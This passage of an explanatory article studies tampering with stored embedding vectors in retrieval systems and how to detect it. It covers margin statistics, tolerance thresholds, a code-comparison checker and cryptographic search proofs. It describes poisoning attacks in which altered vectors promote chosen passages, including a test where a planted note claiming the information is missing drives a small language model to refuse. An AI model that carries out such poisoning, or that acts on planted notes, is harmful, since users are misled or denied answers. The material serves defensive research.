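They measured margins on SQuAD with two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM). The law applies only when the right passage initially ranks first, which left 3,648 questions for BGE-M3 and 3,301 for MiniLM. The median margin was 5.2° for BGE-M3 and 7.4° for MiniLM, but one in twenty questions had a margin below 0.6° with BGE-M3 or 0.8° with MiniLM.

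The columns marked "exact" assume the attacker knows the wording of the user's question. In the other columns, the attacker knows only different questions about the same passage and turns the competitor's vector towards the average of those questions' vectors.

| Tolerance τ | Turn allowed | BGE-M3, exact | BGE-M3, other questions | MiniLM, exact | MiniLM, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
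| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 4.5% | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 21.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 99.6% | 62.2% | 91.9% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 100% | 81.2% | 98.4% | 44.0% |

The top row shows the tolerance needed to absorb differences between 32-bit results from x86 and ARM processors. A company that recomputes its vectors at full precision can use a tolerance this strict and leave very few questions exposed, so it has no technical reason to choose a looser threshold such as 0.999 or 0.99.

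The bottom row is for a checker that uses dynamic 8-bit calculation to save time. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis embedded 1,745 pieces of text with MiniLM at 8-bit and 32-bit precision and set the tolerance to accept about 99.9% of the 8-bit vectors. This tolerance is very loose, but it still rejected two untampered vectors. They didn't measure an 8-bit version of BGE-M3, so the BGE-M3 figures in that row assume it needs the same tolerance.

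Several qualifications make the practical risk smaller than the table suggests:

- An exposed question is one where some alteration would work. The attacker may need a different alteration for each question, so one altered database wouldn't necessarily mislead 24.6% of users.
- The right passage didn't rank first for 22% of questions with BGE-M3 and 30% with MiniLM. Counting all questions, the exposed share at τ = 0.999 falls to about 19% and 12%.
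- The nearest competitor may be harmless. In ArguAna, a collection of arguments, up to 5.5% of questions were exposed at the strictest tolerance, but most of these involved two copies of the same document. Without exact duplicates, the figure was at most 1.2% in any of the five collections tested.

Margins were small in the other collections too. Median margins ranged from 2.1° to 3.2° in ArguAna and from 5.1° to 7.2° in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. All five collections are in English, and a company's handbook could have larger or smaller margins. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which funded the study and sells software in this area, but they released the code and data so that others can check the results.

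### Compressed vectors need a loose tolerance

Many databases keep only a compressed version of each vector. A checker that compares this version with a recomputed vector has to allow for compression error as well as rounding. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance just loose enough to accept every genuine vector and applied the margin law to the five collections and two models.

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions exposed |
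|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.35–0.56° | 2–14.5% |
| 4-bit numbers | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| One bit per number (its sign) | 41–47° | 100% |

The large errors in the last row are unavoidable. If a vector's numbers follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine between the vector and the vector of its signs is about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, an angle of 37°. Some vectors have larger angles than this, and the tolerance has to accept those too.

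To test a real attack, the researchers loaded 57,638 financial documents into FAISS, an open-source library for vector search, using product quantisation. This format stores each vector as codes, which are entry numbers in a table called a codebook. For each of 60 questions, they chose an irrelevant document that had ranked between 11th and 60th. They changed its codes to raise its score as much as possible, then undid the least useful changes until the vector passed the check.

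All 60 altered vectors passed the check, and 15 of the 60 documents (25%) ranked first. The margin law gives 100% for this format, but it applies to an attacker who can use the nearest competitor and turn its vector in any direction. In this experiment, the attacker had to promote a more distant document using the codebook's entries. A better search for codes might succeed more often. FAISS doesn't audit vectors, so the experiment shows a weakness in this kind of check, not in FAISS.

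A company that can accept some false alarms would benefit from a stricter tolerance. It could investigate the few untampered vectors with the largest errors instead of loosening the check for every vector. With product quantisation, however, even a typical error is probably larger than most margins.

### Comparing codes

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis avoid the loose tolerance by comparing the stored codes directly. The checker takes these steps for each passage:

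1. It embeds the text with its own copy of the model.
2. It compresses the result with the database's codebook or rounding levels, which gives its own code for each part of the vector.
3. It marks a code as ambiguous if the recomputed value is so close to a boundary that rounding noise could have produced the neighbouring code.
4. It accepts the vector only if every stored code matches its own, apart from ambiguous ones, which may also match the neighbour.
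5. It replaces any differing ambiguous codes with its own.

Suppose a format rounds numbers to the nearest 0.1, and rounding noise is at most 0.0000003. The boundary between 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.15.

| Recomputed number | Checker's own code | Stored codes it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1500001 | 0.2 | 0.2, or 0.1, which it changes to 0.2 |

The allowance covers only calculation noise, because the checker repeats the compression and gets the same compression error. Rotating a 1,536-number vector by 6° changes a typical number by 0.003, about ten thousand times the noise in this example. Some formats are so coarse that a small rotation changes no codes, but then the stored vector doesn't change either.

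The researchers tested the method between an NVIDIA graphics processor and an x86 processor, between the two processors of an Apple M2 laptop, and between an x86 machine and a Raspberry Pi 5. With no allowance for ambiguity, about 99% of honest MiniLM vectors and 91% of honest BGE-M3 vectors passed in the 8-bit format. With an allowance of 0.0000003 for MiniLM and 0.000003 for BGE-M3, all passed. Another model or machine may need a different allowance.

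Product quantisation makes a check by angle almost useless, but it works very well here. At least 99.99% of vectors matched without any allowance, because product quantisation has relatively few boundaries and noise rarely pushes a value across one.

The last step stops a dishonest publisher from picking whichever ambiguous codes favour a chosen passage. At the calibrated allowances, that freedom exposed no questions with MiniLM and at most 0.16% with BGE-M3.

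The checker recomputes every vector, so a company could protect the search equally well by overwriting the stored ones without comparing the codes. Comparing them first lets the company find out if somebody has tampered with the database, which gives it a reason to investigate.

### What recomputation costs

On the Apple laptop's main processor, MiniLM embedded the 57,638 financial documents in 277 seconds, or about 208 a second. At that speed, a 500-passage handbook would take under three seconds and a million passages about 80 minutes. BGE-M3 took 966 seconds for 5,000 documents, so a million would take more than two days. The laptop's graphics processor roughly halved that time.

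Checking vectors is harder on a small device that also runs the language model. The Raspberry Pi embedded 1,745 pieces of text with MiniLM in 73 seconds at 32-bit precision. Checking eight passages a second while the language model was answering slowed its output by 23 to 31%, and running the embedding model at full speed slowed it by 64 to 74%. The check can wait until nobody is asking questions, provided the device doesn't search the new vectors before then.

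### A test on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tested how a loose tolerance affects answers. The Raspberry Pi ran Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from 2024, and answered 100 SQuAD questions using the three highest-ranked passages. The attacker added an editorial note stating that the collection didn't contain the requested information. For each question, the researchers gave the note a vector as close to the question's as the tolerance allowed.

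| Condition | Note reached the language model | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Attack, τ = 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Attack, τ = 0.904 (the 8-bit tolerance) | 94% | 39% | 50% |

At τ = 0.999, the attack had almost no effect, even though the margin law predicts that 17% of questions are at risk with the same embedding model. That prediction applies when the attacker can use whichever passage is already closest. The note was unrelated to the questions, so a 2.6° rotation was rarely enough to bring it into the top three. An attacker who wants to deliver one particular text therefore needs a much looser tolerance than one who only wants to swap two similar rules.

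The 94% comes from using a separate vector for each question, so a single copy of the note would have reached far fewer questions. A stronger language model might also have found the answer in the other passages.

### What the check takes for granted

Recomputation only works with a trusted embedding model. An altered model would produce the same misleading vector again, so the check would pass. The same is true of an altered tokenizer, unless the checker has a clean copy. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore recommend recording hashes of the model version, the tokenizer and the settings. They also warn against accepting the codebook from the party whose codes are being checked.

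With a closed model such as OpenAI's, the company has to rely on the provider for the second vector too.

The check also assumes the text can be trusted. If somebody changes the number of leave days in passage A and embeds the new text correctly, the vector still matches. The researchers tried to catch such edits with a language model trained to spot contradictions, but it did worse than guessing because it classified a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. Requiring several editors to sign any change to an existing passage worked better. Together with the other update checks, such as version numbers and hashes, this requirement blocked all 12 structural attacks tested, which were attempts to break the update rules.

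Correct vectors also give no protection against deleted graph links or malicious code on the server, either of which can change the results.

### Proving that a search ran correctly

Researchers in cryptography have developed ways for a database to prove that it ran a search as agreed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, explain a simple method based on a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one:

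1. The owner of the data hashes each entry's identifier, vector and graph links together. The owner then combines these hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one remains, and signs it.
2. For each search, the server sends the result along with every entry it examined and the extra hashes needed to rebuild the final one.
3. The customer's software rebuilds the final hash, checks the signature and repeats the search on the entries it received.

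If the server has changed a vector or deleted a link, the final hash won't match. If it skipped part of the search, the customer's software will look for an entry that the server didn't send.

The drawback is the amount of data. One search with OpenAI's 3,072-number vectors required 78 megabytes, 93% of it vectors. That works out to roughly 6,000 vectors.

Zhou and colleagues reduce this with a system called VIDA. For each vector, the server sends a short cryptographic commitment that fixes the vector's value. It also sends one combined proof that the distances are correct. On a 40-megabit mobile connection, a search took 0.63 seconds, compared with 16.7 seconds for ANNProof, an earlier Merkle-tree system. The owner builds the index only once, but building it took about 5.5 times as long on average.

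Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. These proofs suit a provider that sells access to a private collection, such as a patent database, and wants to hide its vectors from customers. The provider publishes a commitment to its index, and later proofs refer to that commitment.

*V3DB*, by Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), creates a proof only when a customer disputes a result. It uses an index that sorts vectors into groups and compresses them with product quantisation, because the fixed steps of such a search are easier to prove than a graph search. *Atlas*, by Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), proves a graph search, HNSW. It rearranges the search into a fixed number of steps and does in advance the work that depends on the size of the database.

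All the times in this table are for a standard set of one million image descriptors with 128 numbers each.

| System | Type of search | Time to create one proof |
|---|---|---|
| V3DB, in a setting chosen for fast proofs | Grouped and compressed | 6.4 seconds |
| zkRAG, as cited by Zhou and colleagues | HNSW | About 26 seconds |
| Atlas | HNSW | 0.8 seconds |

The tests used different machines and settings, so the comparison is approximate. V3DB's search is also less accurate. In that setting, it ranked the true nearest vector first for only 45% of queries, though the same kind of index did no better without proofs. V3DB can also need a lot of memory, with the largest configuration in its main performance test using 447 gigabytes. Atlas took 2.0 seconds with 100 million vectors, and customers can check its 16.5-kilobyte proof for the smaller set in 40 milliseconds. But text embeddings are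 often much longer than 128 numbers, so proofs for them could take longer.

None of these systems checks that a vector matches its text. Zhou and colleagues assume that the owner of the data is honest. Avramov and colleagues prove that the search followed the committed index, but not that the index was properly built. Qiu and colleagues leave the embedding step out of the proof. If someone rotates passage B's vector before the owner signs the index, the search correctly returns B and the proof is valid. The same happens if an embedding service rotates the question's vector. A company that wants both guarantees has to check the vectors against their text before committing to the index. It also needs a reliable way to know which commitment is current, because otherwise the provider could search last year's handbook and still produce a valid proof.

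Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually help with closed embedding models too. Researchers have built systems that prove, without revealing a neural network's weights, that the network produced a given output. A provider could use one to show that it embedded a passage with the same model it uses for everyone else, although this wouldn't reveal a backdoor in that model. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Avramov and colleagues measure how much computation such a proof would need for embeddings.

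Proofs of search are most useful when a collection is too large for the customer to keep a copy, or when the provider won't share it. The company with the staff handbook has neither problem. It could store all 500 vectors itself and compare each question with every one of them in a fraction of a second.
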